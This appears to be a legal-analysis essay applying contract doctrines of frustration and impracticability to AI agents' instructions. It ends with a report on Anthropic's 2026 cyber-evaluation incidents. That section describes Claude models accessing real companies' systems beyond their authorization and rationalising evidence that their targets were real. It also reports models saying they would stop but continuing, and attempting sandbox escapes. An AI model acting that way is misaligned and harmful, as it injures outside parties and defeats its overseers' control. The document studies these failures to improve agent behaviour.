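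Vaughan Williams accepted only inferences that were necessary and rested on circumstances both parties recognized. An AI agent should probably be almost as demanding before it acts on an unstated purpose, especially since Arbel and Hoffman's results suggest that it will guess worst when a company wants something unusual. If the purpose is only a plausible guess, the agent can ask the principal whether it is right.

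Agents can also mistake a side benefit for the purpose. Suppose the company's message also mentions that the hotel has a pleasant roof terrace for drinks, and the terrace then closes for repairs. An agent that treated the terrace as the point of the booking would abandon 40 rooms that the guests still need. The opposite mistake is to let a side benefit justify a task whose main purpose has gone. After the conference is cancelled, the booking would still earn loyalty points, and an agent trained to finish tasks may treat them as a reason to go ahead. In both cases the agent can imagine removing one fact at a time and ask whether the company would still have wanted the booking. The company would still have wanted the rooms without the terrace, but without the conference it would not have paid €21,600 for points.

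How broadly the agent describes the purpose also matters, as it did at Canary Wharf. If the agent describes it as "bringing people together", it might think it may spend the budget on video equipment when the conference is cancelled. An agent that describes it as "a conference in the large ballroom" might stop when the organizers move the event to the room next door. The safest description is probably the one that explains the details of the instruction. Forty beds for three nights near a venue make sense if people are traveling to an event there.

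### The conference is cancelled

Suppose the AI agent has not yet booked when it learns that the conference is off. The hotel is open and has 40 rooms at €180, so the agent could still book them. It should not, because the only evident reason for the rooms has gone. It should tell the company what it learned, where it learned it, and that it has not booked. It may have misread the news, or the company may have another use for the rooms. If the company still wants them, the agent should book them, just as the cabman must drive to Epsom even if the race is cancelled.

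If the agent has already made the booking, *Krell* is unlikely to release the company from its contract with the hotel. Smith remarked that the case would have been very different if Henry had taken a hotel room at a rate raised by coronation demand. A hotel that sells beds to anyone resembles the cabman, even if it knows about the conference. If the company called off the event itself, that decision would be a further obstacle to claiming frustration. Unless the booking terms allow cancellation, the company probably owes €21,600. The agent should therefore not withhold payment or tell the hotel that the contract has ended. It should quickly report the cancellation terms and any deadline to the company, so that the company can limit its loss.

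### Half the guests stay at home

If the organizers move the conference online for only half the guests and the company has already booked 40 rooms, its claim to be released is weaker still, because the purpose has only partly failed. Hutton likewise could still show his passengers the fleet. In *Lloyd v. Murphy*, a 1944 California case that Weiskopf cites, a tenant remained bound because government regulations had restricted but not ended the use of the premises.

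If the agent has not yet booked any rooms, the same reasoning would give a poor answer. Contract law treats a partly surviving purpose as a reason to hold the parties to the whole bargain. An agent that copied this would book 40 rooms when the company seems to need about 20, wasting €10,800. Booking nothing, as if the purpose were gone, would be worse for the guests who are still coming. A court decides whether the whole contract should end, but the agent can consider which part of the instruction still makes sense.

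The hotel, dates and price still fit, and only the number of rooms is in doubt. The agent should ask how many rooms the company wants and include the price for each number. There is a case for booking 20 without asking, since they are part of what the company authorized, but the agent does not know that each absent guest means one room fewer. Some guests may have planned to share, and the company may want to invite others. The rate of €180 may also depend on the size of the group. If the hotel charged €210 a room for a smaller booking, 20 rooms would cost €12,600, which is within the budget but at a higher rate than the company named. If rooms are selling fast and nobody answers, booking the 20 that the remaining guests appear to need is easier to defend than booking all 40.

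## The basic-assumption test and the question of foreseeability

A contract takes for granted more than the purpose that both sides understand. A sale or a voyage may also depend on an open canal, a working power line or a steady supply of oil. American law handles all of these by asking whether the failed assumption was basic to the contract. For sales of goods, the test is in section 2-615 of the Uniform Commercial Code. Chajet (1975), in *Contractual Excuse Based on a Failure of Presupposed Conditions*, reported that 49 states had adopted the Code.

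### The four parts of section 2-615(a)

Under paragraph (a) of the New York State Senate's *Excuse by Failure of Presupposed Conditions*, a seller who delivers late, or not at all, commits no breach if performance has become impracticable through "the occurrence of a contingency the non-occurrence of which was a basic assumption" of the contract, meaning an event the parties assumed would not happen. The seller must also notify the buyer and share out fairly whatever he can still supply. The protection does not apply so far as he "may have assumed a greater obligation", such as by promising to perform regardless.

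The drafters chose not to give a complete list of events. Their official comments, which the D.C. Council publishes with its version of the section, mention war, embargo, local crop failure and the unforeseen shutdown of a major source of supply. The comments are not law, as Chajet points out, but judges rely on them heavily.

Dagan and Somech (2021), in *When Contract's Basic Assumptions Fail*, use factories in the coronavirus crisis to illustrate what counts as a basic assumption. If the state bans production, a basic assumption has failed, because both sides took it for granted that the factory could lawfully make the goods. If the state permits production but imposes costly conditions, the manufacturer may lose money, but the parties shared no assumption about his profits. The official comments draw a similar line for buyers. A manufacturer who orders fuel for his plant makes "a general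 deal in the general market", and the seller need not care whether the plant keeps running. A subcontractor's order may be different if both sides know it depends on one government war contract, because the government can end that contract.

Impracticability is a matter of degree. Under comment 4, increased cost excuses performance only if an unforeseen event has caused it and has altered "the essential nature of the performance". A rise or collapse in the market is no excuse by itself, because business people agree fixed prices to cover that risk. Courts have not said how large a cost increase must be. Wirtz (2012), in *Revolting Developments*, describes a California company that had agreed to extract gravel from land in a dry gulch and hit the water table. Its cost rose tenfold, and the court excused the company. A federal court in Iowa denied relief to a seller whose costs rose by 52.2%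 and who stood to lose about $2.7 million. Wirtz complains that judges compare percentages with those in earlier cases without asking why the earlier percentages were too low. He would at least require the promisor to prove a real loss.

The last part concerns risks that the seller agreed to carry, whether or not in writing. Under Comment 8, the seller has no excuse when an event was "sufficiently foreshadowed at the time of contracting" to count among the business risks that the parties bargained over. Sometimes the price clause assigns the risk. Wirtz cites an ethanol contract in which the price rose with the seller's costs up to a ceiling. When those costs rose much faster than expected, the judge held that the ceiling put the rest of the increase on the seller.

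Section 261 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts has the same structure, but it covers services as well as goods and protects either party, not only sellers. It also expressly requires that the event occur without the promisor's fault, and it replaces the phrase about a greater obligation with an exception where "the language or the circumstances indicate the contrary".

The Code's and the Restatement's drafters seem to have disagreed about foresight. Comments 1 and 4 to the Code refer to "unforeseen" events. The Restatement's drafters wrote that the absence of an event can be a basic assumption even if the event was foreseeable or actually foreseen, since people who negotiate a complex agreement cannot settle every unlikely contingency. Chajet noticed that foresight can count against a seller twice under the Code, because it suggests both that the event's absence was not a basic assumption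 and that the seller accepted the risk.

### The long way to Iran

The D.C. Circuit's *Transatlantic Financing Corp. v. United States* (1966) shows how a court works through the test. On 2 October 1956 Transatlantic, which operated the SS *Christos*, contracted with the United States government to carry a cargo of wheat from a port on the Gulf of Mexico to Iran. Egypt had nationalized the Suez Canal company in July. The contract specified where the voyage would begin and end but not the route.

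The ship left Galveston on 27 October on a course for Gibraltar and the canal. Israel invaded Egypt two days later, Britain and France followed, and on 2 November Egypt sank ships in the canal and closed it. Transatlantic asked an official at the Department of Agriculture for instructions and extra payment. He answered that the company had to perform but could file a claim. Transatlantic later conceded that he had no authority to bind the government. The *Christos* went around the Cape of Good Hope, which added about 3,000 miles to a 10,000-mile voyage, and arrived on 30 December. Transatlantic sued for the detour's additional cost of $43,972, about 14% of the contract price of $305,842.92.

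Judge J. Skelly Wright first asked whether something unexpected had happened. It had, because parties who name no route presumably expect the usual one, which in October 1956 ran through Suez.

He then asked whether the contract or trade custom had put the risk of closure on one side, and found that neither had. The government could still argue from comment 8, since shipping companies knew the canal might become dangerous and the tension had no doubt affected freight rates. Wright thought this arguable but rejected it. "Foreseeability or even recognition of a risk does not necessarily prove its allocation," he wrote. People leave known risks out of contracts because they cannot agree about them or are too busy. The nationalization of the canal company also did not mean that anyone would block the canal.

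Transatlantic's awareness still hurt its case, because Wright took it as a sign that the company was willing to accept abnormal risks. He therefore judged the detour more strictly than he would have after a complete surprise. The longer route did not endanger the wheat, the ship and crew were fit for it, and a shipowner was better placed than the government to insure against war. The only remaining ground was the added expense, and Wright held that 14% was not enough.

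Wright did not say how large a cost increase would have been enough to excuse the carrier. Wirtz criticizes him for this, though he wrongly puts the increase in *Transatlantic* at one third. The increase was nearly a third in *American Trading*, another Suez case, which the carrier also lost. Wirtz also suspects that the Suez carriers hurt their claims by behaving responsibly, because it is hard to persuade a judge that a voyage was legally impossible after completing it.

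### Gulf Oil and the energy crisis

Other courts have treated foresight as a complete bar to excuse. Justice Traynor of the California Supreme Court explained why in *Lloyd v. Murphy*, the 1944 case of the tenant who had leased premises to sell new cars before the wartime government restricted such sales. If the parties could have foreseen the event, he wrote, they should have provided for it, and their silence suggests that the promisor accepted the risk. This resembles the argument in *Paradine v. Jane* that the tenant could have asked for a clause about armies.

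A well-known example is *Eastern Air Lines, Inc. v. Gulf Oil Corp* (1975), decided by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida. In June 1972 Gulf agreed to supply Eastern with jet fuel until January 1977, at a price tied to the posted price of a Texas crude oil, as listed in a trade publication. In 1973 the U.S. government froze the price of "old" oil, the amount a well had already been producing, and left the price of additional production uncontrolled. An Arab embargo began that October, and by mid-January 1974 the oil-exporting countries had raised their prices by some 400%. Uncontrolled oil in the United States rose from about $5 to $11 a barrel, but the trade publication listed only the frozen price. In March 1974 Gulf told Eastern to pay more or lose its supply within fifteen days, and Eastern sued.

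Gulf lost mainly because it did not prove any hardship. It claimed that crude oil cost it about $10 a barrel, but that figure included profits its subsidiaries made by selling oil to one another. Gulf's books showed that oil from its own American wells cost about $2.44 a barrel. The company earned more than $1 billion in 1974, its best year up to then.

The court added that Gulf would have lost even if it had proved great hardship, because the crisis was reasonably foreseeable. Governments in the Middle East had repeatedly interrupted the oil trade. Eastern's negotiator had told his superior that rising crude prices were "a fact of life". Gulf drafted the contract knowing these risks and could have protected itself against them.

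That reasoning is persuasive for the rise in oil prices, since the contract contained a clause for exactly such rises. It is much weaker for the split between old and new oil, which the court itself called "completely without precedent". The court held that Gulf should have foreseen this as well, because price controls were changing constantly and Gulf was in regular contact with officials. In effect, it asked whether Gulf could have foreseen some change in the controls. Anyone in the industry could have foreseen that much, and the answer would have been the same whatever the government did next. A judge who wants to refuse an excuse can nearly always find a description of the event broad enough to make it foreseeable. (Mr Justice Smith faced a similar choice over the European Medicines Agency's lease, when he treated the event as the agency's departure and not as Brexit.)

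### A thunderstorm at Wolf Trap

In *Opera Company of Boston v. Wolf Trap Foundation for the Performing Arts* (1987), the Fourth Circuit rejected the rule that foreseeability bars the defense. The Wolf Trap Foundation had agreed to pay the opera company $272,000 for four performances in June 1980 at a theater in a national park, and to provide the lighting. On the last evening, a thunderstorm cut off the power about an hour and a half before the performance. Thousands of people were already in the park and thousands more were on their way. The Park Service did not want them walking on unlit paths through the woods in a lightning storm, so it urged the foundation to cancel. The foundation agreed and did not make the final payment.

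The trial judge found that the theater had lost power before and that another failure was foreseeable, so he refused to excuse the foundation. The Fourth Circuit reversed. It quoted an earlier judge who had warned that requiring complete unforeseeability would "practically destroy" the doctrine, since anyone can foresee that a promisor might die or a ship might burn. It also quoted Williston's treatise on contracts, which treats foreseeability as a question of degree. The court held that the trial judge should have asked whether a power failure was likely enough that the foundation should have guarded against it or written a clause about it. It sent the case back for findings on that question without finally excusing the foundation.

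One of the three judges dissented, although he admired the majority's account of the law. He relied on a statement by a foundation official, Craig Hankenson, who wrote that the theater had lost power several times and that he had raised the need for emergency power the previous summer. The dissenter said the foundation could have protected itself with a single sentence in the contract but had not done so.

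The dissenter's evidence is strong, and the foundation might well lose under the majority's own test. But that test requires a judge to consider how often the power had failed and what a generator would have cost. Under the foreseeability bar, the foundation would lose because somebody could have imagined a storm. The choice of rule probably made no difference to Gulf, which had proved no hardship and whose contract was full of expectations about oil prices. The choice matters when an event is imaginable but unlikely, like the fire at the Surrey Music Hall.

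### Scholars who would soften the bar or drop it

Wirtz reports that scholars have widely criticized the foreseeability bar, and he calls foreseeability "a kind of wild card". One court refused to release a seller because the seller should have foreseen a train wreck. Another released buyers of desert land who had not tested for water before signing, though they wanted to grow jojoba, a thirsty plant. That was a case of mistake, since the water had never been within reach. Wirtz would drop foreseeability as a separate question and ask whether the promisor's assumption was reasonable, a test the jojoba growers would presumably fail.

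Wirtz would also stop asking whether the other side shared the assumption. The court in the jojoba case found that the sellers had expected water too, but Wirtz sees no evidence for this. The sellers may have thought the buyers were taking a big gamble.

In Wirtz's account, Melvin Eisenberg and Allan Farnsworth are more comfortable with shared assumptions because they accept that an assumption can be tacit. Farnsworth's example is a person who steps into a room assuming, without thinking about it, that it has a floor. Eisenberg discussed tacit assumptions of this kind in part of a 2009 article. Wirtz does not find the floor analogy very satisfying when a court has to decide what the other party assumed about a risk.

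His objection is sound for cases such as the jojoba sale, where one side may have had no view at all. The idea of tacit assumptions is still a good argument against the bar. The person at the door would agree, if asked, that floors can collapse, but she still took this one for granted. Likewise, the owners of the Surrey Music Hall could have foreseen a fire if anyone had raised the possibility, but both sides planned four concerts without considering it.

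Chajet gives foreseeability more weight. He places events on a scale from completely foreseeable to completely unforeseeable, and treats a position near the foreseeable end as strong evidence against an excuse. He would apply this even when a government order stops the seller, which section 2-615(a) lists as a separate ground. His position is compatible with *Wolf Trap* if judges weigh foreseeability along with the other evidence. Treating it this way seems the best of these views, because the likelihood of an event is some evidence of what the parties took for granted.

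### Stated, tacit and incidental premises

These judges and scholars were not writing about AI agents, so applying their test to an instruction is an inference. For each fact behind its instruction, an AI agent could ask whether the principal stated it and whether the task depends on it.

Some premises are stated. In the hotel example, the company has said that the rooms are for a conference and cost €180 a night. An agent can compare these statements with what it finds, so it can notice if the hotel quotes another price.

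Other premises are tacit. The company has not said that the hotel is open to guests, that it has running water, or that no colleague has already booked, because nobody doubts these things. Tacit premises are easy to overlook, but they are often more important than the written ones. An agent that checked only the written premises might find that the dates, price and number of rooms matched, and book a hotel whose water the city had just cut off.

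A third group is incidental. The company would have wanted the booking even if the hotel had no roof terrace, for example. The Code's drafters made the same distinction in comment 7, under which the failure of conditions that concern only "convenience or collateral values" is not a complete excuse.

Wirtz's doubt about shared assumptions applies even more strongly to instructions than to contracts, because only the company's assumptions count. If an agent expected to finish a task with one phone call and needs ten, its assumption was also wrong, but that gives it no reason to stop.

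The requirement of impracticability does not transfer well either, because the agency rule on changed circumstances may require a legal agent to pause even when the task is easy. For an AI agent, the useful part of section 2-615(a) is therefore the idea of a basic assumption, without the high threshold of hardship that courts add.

### When the principal saw the change coming

In a contract case, foresight counts against the party who wants to be released, since that party could have bargained for protection. An AI agent has had no such opportunity, so it does not matter what the agent could have foreseen. The principal's foresight still matters because it is evidence of what the principal wants. If a company knew that a hotel would be noisy with building work and told the agent to book it anyway, the noise does not mean that a premise of the instruction has failed.

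The agent should be careful with this reasoning, because it can share the weakness of the foreseeability bar. Any company knows that hotels raise prices, organizers cancel conferences and buildings burn. An agent that assumed the company had accepted the risk of every imaginable event would never stop. Wright's distinction between recognizing a risk and allocating it helps here. The agent needs evidence that the company made a decision about the change, and general knowledge that such changes happen is not evidence of a decision.

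The record sometimes contains this evidence. Courts have found foresight in ordinary papers, such as the Eastern negotiator's advice to his superior and Hankenson's account of his warning about the power supply. An AI agent might have the company's earlier messages, its calendar and its correspondence with the hotel. A message such as "they are renovating the lobby, but book it anyway" shows that the company accepted work in the lobby, but not that it accepted a renovation that spreads to the bedrooms. Similarly, the nationalization of the canal company did not mean that anyone had accepted a blocked canal.

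A record that only shows the principal received some information is harder to interpret. Suppose the hotel wrote to the manager on Monday that its rate would go up to €225, and on Tuesday she told the agent to book at €180. She may have persuaded the hotel to keep the old rate, or she may have forgotten the letter or never read it. The letter proves at most that she had been told, and her instruction suggests she did not expect to pay €225. The agent could ask the hotel whether it had agreed to €180 and, if it had not, would have to go back to the manager.

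If the agent wrongly concludes that the manager foresaw the change, it may commit her company to a purchase she never approved, whereas the opposite mistake leads it to ask her a question she finds unnecessary. Unless waiting would itself do serious harm, the agent should therefore treat the change as foreseen and accepted only when the record clearly shows it.

### The hotel raises its price by 25 percent

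Suppose the company has given the usual instruction for 40 rooms over 3 nights, and the rate goes up by a quarter before the agent books. At €225 per room per night, the total is €27,000, which is €5,400 more than the company expected and €2,000 over its €25,000 budget.

A human business that had promised to deliver the rooms for a fixed €21,600 would almost certainly have to absorb the increase. LexPlug's case summary *Maple Farms, Inc. v. City School District* reports that a 23% rise in the cost of raw milk did not excuse the seller under section 2-615. Even the much larger increase in the Iowa case did not release the seller. An agent that relied on these cases would conclude that 25% is an ordinary market movement and book the rooms.

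That would be wrong, because those sellers were paying the extra cost themselves. They had promised a fixed price, and their customers were entitled to it. The AI agent has sold nothing and would be spending the company's money. A price that is a business risk in a contract can be a basic premise of an instruction, and here the company stated that premise.

The budget makes the case easier still, because it limits the agent's authority even when the price changes. It is also the best evidence of what the company foresaw. By allowing €25,000 for a booking that should cost €21,600, the company apparently accepted that the price might rise as far as that limit. If the rate had risen by 10% to €198, the total would have been €23,760, and the agent could reasonably have booked and reported the difference, unless something in the record suggested that the remaining money was for meals. A 25% rise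 exceeds the budget. The agent should leave the rooms unbooked and tell the company the new rate, the total and the amount by which it exceeds the budget.

If the agent has already booked at €180 and the hotel then demands €225, the hotel is now the promisor, and the cases about rising costs apply directly. (Hotel rooms are not goods, so under American law the Restatement's rule would govern.) Unless the booking terms let the hotel change its rate, a cost increase of this size would not excuse it from honoring the price.

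The hotel may still ask for more money. Under the Code's official comments on contract modifications, reproduced in CALI's *Official Comments to Article 2*, a market shift can be a legitimate reason to seek new terms even when it does not excuse performance. The agent can pass the request on, but it has no authority to agree to €225. The company already has a contract for its 40 rooms at €21,600, and only the company can decide whether to give that up.

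## How AI agents recognize, or explain away, a failed premise

A judge ruling on a failed premise already knows that it failed. When Krell sued Henry, it was common knowledge in London that no procession had passed the flat on the hired days. An AI agent has to discover the failure in the middle of its task, from signs that may be incomplete, and sometimes after hours of work on a plan that depends on the premise. It may miss the signs or, as several AI models did during security tests in 2026, see them and find reasons to carry on.

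### Told that there was no internet

Before releasing its Claude models, Anthropic tests how well they can hack. In a typical test, the model must retrieve a hidden piece of information from another machine in a fictional setting. Anthropic told the models in the prompt that they were in a simulation and had no internet access. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the outside firm that built these tests, knew that a configuration error had given the models internet access. In seven runs, four models gained unauthorized access to the systems of real organizations unconnected to the tests.

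Anthropic found three of the four incidents in July by searching 141,006 test runs, and described them in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It found the fourth, which dated from January, in August. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts of what models wrote and did found no other case as serious.

A contract lawyer would class the false statement about the internet as a mistake, since it was wrong from the start. The models had some reason to trust the statement because it came directly from their principal. Such tests also often include realistic details, so a convincing website did not prove that the internet was real. The prompts also did not limit where the models could look for the hidden information.

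### Anthropic's two explanations

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model doesn't behave as its makers intend. It argued that the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems they met were simulations. It acknowledged that Claude Mythos 5 had gone to lengths that fell short of ideal behavior, and that Claude Opus 4.7 had continued after recognizing that its target was real. But it took most of what the models wrote about their beliefs at face value.

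A post on the forum LessWrong, *claude also hacked external companies during cyber evals*, objected that Anthropic was defending the model by appealing to its beliefs, and called for better thinking about beliefs that come from motivated reasoning. By the end of August, Anthropic itself, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), listed motivated reasoning among the likely causes, along with a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

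Anthropic published its full revision on September 9 in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It now attributed the models' behavior to biased reasoning, meaning that a model interprets evidence selectively in ways that justify what it is doing, and to recklessness, meaning a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic also conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they said they believed. It still found no sign that any model had pursued a goal of its own or tried to hide its actions.

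The two explanations differ mainly on whether the models' belief was genuine, which is hard to establish for an AI system. Agency law can partly avoid this question because its rule on changed circumstances depends on what a legal agent *should* conclude. Sincerity does not protect a legal agent whose belief contradicts the evidence in front of him. If the same standard applied to an AI agent, which is an inference, it would be enough to ask what a careful agent would have concluded from the evidence, and Anthropic's experiments come close to answering that.

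### What Mythos 5 made of the evidence

Early in its run, Mythos 5 settled on a plan that would harm outsiders if the internet was real. It recognized this, writing that on the real internet the plan would be an attack and "NOT okay", but then decided it was fairly confident it was in a simulation. According to Anthropic, one of the model's reasons was that the computers' clocks showed the year 2026. Models learn from text that ends some time before anyone uses them, so a correct date can look wrong to them. Mythos 5 was in effect using its own outdated assumption about the date to defend the false premise that Anthropic had given it.

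To test whether Mythos 5 could read the evidence correctly, Anthropic showed each result the model had received during the incident to a separate copy of it, without the preceding context, and asked whether the result came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly done so in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. It had described the results as part of the simulation in 72% of its actions and had not addressed the question in 27%.

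This comparison probably overstates the bias. The copies had to answer a direct question, while the original could ignore it. The original also had the prompt, and an agent whose principal has told it there is no internet should need more persuading than one that has been told nothing. But a gap between 79% and 1% is very large to come from these differences alone, and another experiment is harder to explain this way.

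Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model, Mythos 5, whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after committing to the plan, the model acknowledged that they might in about 88% of its answers. Some 180 actions later, it did so in about 15%, and for a long stretch after that the figure was close to zero. The prompt had not changed, but the evidence that the internet was real had grown, and so had the record of the model's own work on the plan.

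The end of the run complicates this account. When a transcript becomes too long, software replaces it with a summary so that the model can continue. After the first replacement, Mythos 5 almost never acknowledged a risk to real systems. After the second, it did so in about 40% of its answers, and later in about 30%. A long record may have sustained the belief, but Anthropic does not explain why the second summary weakened it and the first did not.

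The model also acknowledged possible harm more often when Anthropic described the question as a private note that the operators would not see, in 27% of answers rather than 13%. When the model admitted some risk and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7%. In one exchange, it first put the chance that its target was real at 5%, but when pressed, it called that figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1 or 2%.

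Mythos 5 treated the question as settled once it thought it was probably in a simulation. The threshold for acting should depend on how much harm a mistake would do, and even a 5% chance that the situation was not a simulation should have been enough to stop an agent whose plan would harm strangers if it was real.

### Hints, plain statements and reminders

Anthropic also tested whether better evidence would have changed what Mythos 5 did. It replayed the transcript from two points, one where the model was still exploring and one where it was about to commit to the plan. At each point, Anthropic edited what the model had just seen, adding hints that the internet was real in some replays and fake in others, then let the model continue for five turns.

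At the point of commitment, hints that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which Mythos 5 wrote that its target might be real from about 11% to 88%. The hints had no clear effect on its actions, and it went outside the test environment in about 45% of replays regardless of the hints. In one replay, it wrote that it was looking at either the real thing or a very complete simulation, and that it would proceed anyway.

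Anthropic got a much stronger effect by inserting one plain statement that the connection led to a live machine on the public internet, not a replica. The model abandoned its original plan in every replay, but in 22% of them it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

Telling an agent plainly that its premise is false does not reliably stop it. In a separate incident, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Mythos 5 a similar exercise with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took actions beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organizations. According to Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, AISI found that the model often acknowledged the risk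 and continued even after being told that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. When Anthropic replayed a transcript from the incident, starting from one point, Mythos 5 began the harmful action 83% of the time, while three other models did so between 0 and 13% of the time.

In replays of the Mythos 5 incident that followed from the configuration error, a warning worked best when it was the last thing the model read. Anthropic replayed the incident from points just before harmful actions and added a user message reminding Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came last, 55% when one turn of its own activity followed the reminder, 45% after two turns, and 40% after three. Without a reminder it never stopped. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and saw the same pattern in the two other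 incidents it examined closely.

Replays have weaknesses. Each one starts partway through the original run, so the model inherits its earlier actions and may continue a course it would not have chosen afresh. Anthropic also cannot reproduce the original environment exactly. Language models graded most of the results, and Anthropic did not check every grade by hand. It trusts differences between versions of an experiment more than any single percentage. The fall from 90% to 40% is such a difference, so it is among the more reliable findings.

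The reminder also differed from the hints in that it concerned what the model was allowed to do, which did not depend on the facts. The hints concerned whether the internet was real, and Mythos 5 could reinterpret them. In August, Anthropic similarly advised its testing partners to express limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment, such as "You do not have internet access". An instruction still applies when the premise fails, much as a well-drafted contract clause does, whereas a claim becomes useless or worse once it turns out to be false.

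### When the target disappeared

One of the four models was an internal research model that Anthropic has not named. Its incident most closely resembles the fire at the Surrey Music Hall, because its assigned target stopped existing partway through the task. The target machine was set to shut itself down after 24 hours. The model went looking for it and reached the real internet.

Unlike Mythos 5, this model investigated. It ran tests, deliberated at great length about whether the internet was real, and wrongly concluded that it was inside a complete replica. The evidence was mixed, since security certificates were genuine, for example, but some replies came back implausibly fast. Anthropic showed the individual pieces of evidence to a separate copy of the model, which judged that 66% of them pointed to the real internet. During the run, the model had judged that 31% did, while calling 38%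 signs of a simulation and 24% ambiguous. When Anthropic replayed the deliberation, the model reached the wrong conclusion 75% of the time, so the original error was not a rare outcome.

The model then entered an unrelated party's system, reasoning that the system was a target for other participants in the exercise. Later it recognized the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped. In July, Anthropic was cautiously hopeful that this showed more advanced models respond better. The September replays weakened that reading, because when Anthropic restarted the model at the moment of recognition, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of cases. If the model's decisions to continue are partly independent of one another, it would probably have stopped eventually, but Anthropic does not know whether they are.

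The model's answers about what it would do were also a poor guide to its behavior. Anthropic asked it 300 times whether it would continue if it knew for certain that its target was real. It answered no in 225 cases, but in 210 of those it continued anyway, usually arguing that the target was simulated. A rule that an agent accepts in principle has little effect if the agent can always decide that the facts do not trigger it.

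The pressure to finish seems to explain much of this. In some replays, Anthropic gave the model only unmistakable evidence that the internet was real. The model never attacked the real systems, but it always started searching for another simulated target. When Anthropic offered it a command for ending the task without penalty, it used the command in every replay that began where the target vanished. Without that command, the model acted like a party in *Taylor v. Caldwell* who knew the music hall had burned down and looked for another hall to treat as the one in the contract.

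An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable, recognized that the task was impossible and tried to abort. The command failed because of another configuration error, and the model tried to give up seven more times. It then entered an outside party's system, which it took to be part of the exercise. The model mentioned the possibility that the system was unrelated in only 1% of its recorded reasoning, and it never questioned there whether it had permission. Anthropic has studied this incident less closely than the others. As far as the evidence goes, the model noticed that the premise of its task had failed, but did not notice that its choice of a new target also rested on a premise, namely that the system was part of the exercise.

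### A real company with the right name

Claude Opus 4.7 had to find a user of a fictional company's chat application. After a long, unsuccessful search, it came across a real company with almost the same name. In its reasoning, it called the company's website real and the people in its records real users, but it continued because it assumed that the company was part of the exercise.

Anthropic questioned the model at different points in the transcript. The model answered yes 89% of the time when asked whether the target was a real operating company, and 75% of the time when asked whether it was authorized to access the system. It usually guessed that the company had some arrangement with the organizers. The model questioned who owned the system or whether it had permission in only 1.5% of Anthropic's replays of key moments.

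Yet when Anthropic asked who exactly had granted the authorization and whether it covered a real company's working system, the model correctly answered every time that it did not have permission.

Changing the evidence confirmed that authorization was the deciding factor. In replays of the unedited transcript, Opus 4.7 accessed the real company's system in about 69% of cases. Adding a registration record showing that the business was several years old made almost no difference, since the model already accepted that the company was real. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted reduced the rate to about 23%, and nearly all of the remaining access was read-only. A firm note from the operator reduced the rate to zero.

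Agency law describes this error, because a legal agent's belief in his authority must rest on what the principal has communicated. Opus 4.7 based its belief on a shared name and its ability to reach the website. Neither communicated a decision by Anthropic about that company, although the misleading prompt and the shared name made the error easier to make. This analysis is an inference, but it suggests that an agent needs to check first whether the facts are as the instruction assumes, and then whether the instruction covers the facts as they are.

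The same thing could happen if the company told its agent to book the Grand Hotel, and the agent found no rooms there but found another Grand Hotel forty kilometers away with 40 rooms at €180. The second hotel is real, and its name, number of rooms and price all match. An agent that checked only those facts would spend €21,600 on rooms in the wrong town.

### Newer models in simulated tests

Anthropic also built tests that imitate the incidents. In the hacking exercise, the only solution is on a simulated internet, outside the stated limits, and an automated auditor steers the scenario to see whether the model will misbehave. The second test consists of ordinary software, data and system-maintenance tasks that a model can't finish without probing or breaking out of its sandbox, the closed environment in which it works. The table gives the share of hacking runs in which each model took at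 least one severely harmful action, and the share of ordinary-task runs in which it tried to leave the sandbox.

| Claude model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox in ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
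| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5, as Anthropic stresses, but in the hacking exercise they did no better than the older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Mythos 5 looks more like an outlier than a stage that the models have passed through. The problem also occurs in ordinary tasks, where the models have improved more clearly over time.

Anthropic warns against reading the rates as forecasts, because the auditor tries to provoke bad behavior and nobody knows how often real tasks are impossible or unclear about permission. In every severely harmful run, the model believed the situation was fake in some way, and in these tests it was right. A test of whether a model can recognize reality has to be convincing enough that a careful model would treat it as real, and Anthropic is not sure its tests are that convincing.

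In a separate test of biased reasoning, each model went through 12 scenarios five times, and a grader scored it from 1 (best) to 10. The Sonnet and Opus models from Sonnet 4 to Opus 4.8 averaged between about 4.5 and 5.9. Mythos Preview, which came before Mythos 5, averaged about 2.4, Mythos 5 about 4, Opus 5 about 1.7, and Mythos 5.1 about 1.6.

Part of the improvement may come from training on tasks that Anthropic made impossible, where the model earns a reward only for accepting failure. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with a few such tasks and another without them. The version without them also learned from a reward that penalized unnecessary clarifying questions. Employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it, but the company now considers leaving out the impossible tasks a mistake. Users like an agent that does not interrupt them, but training for this preference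 may teach agents not to notice reasons to interrupt.

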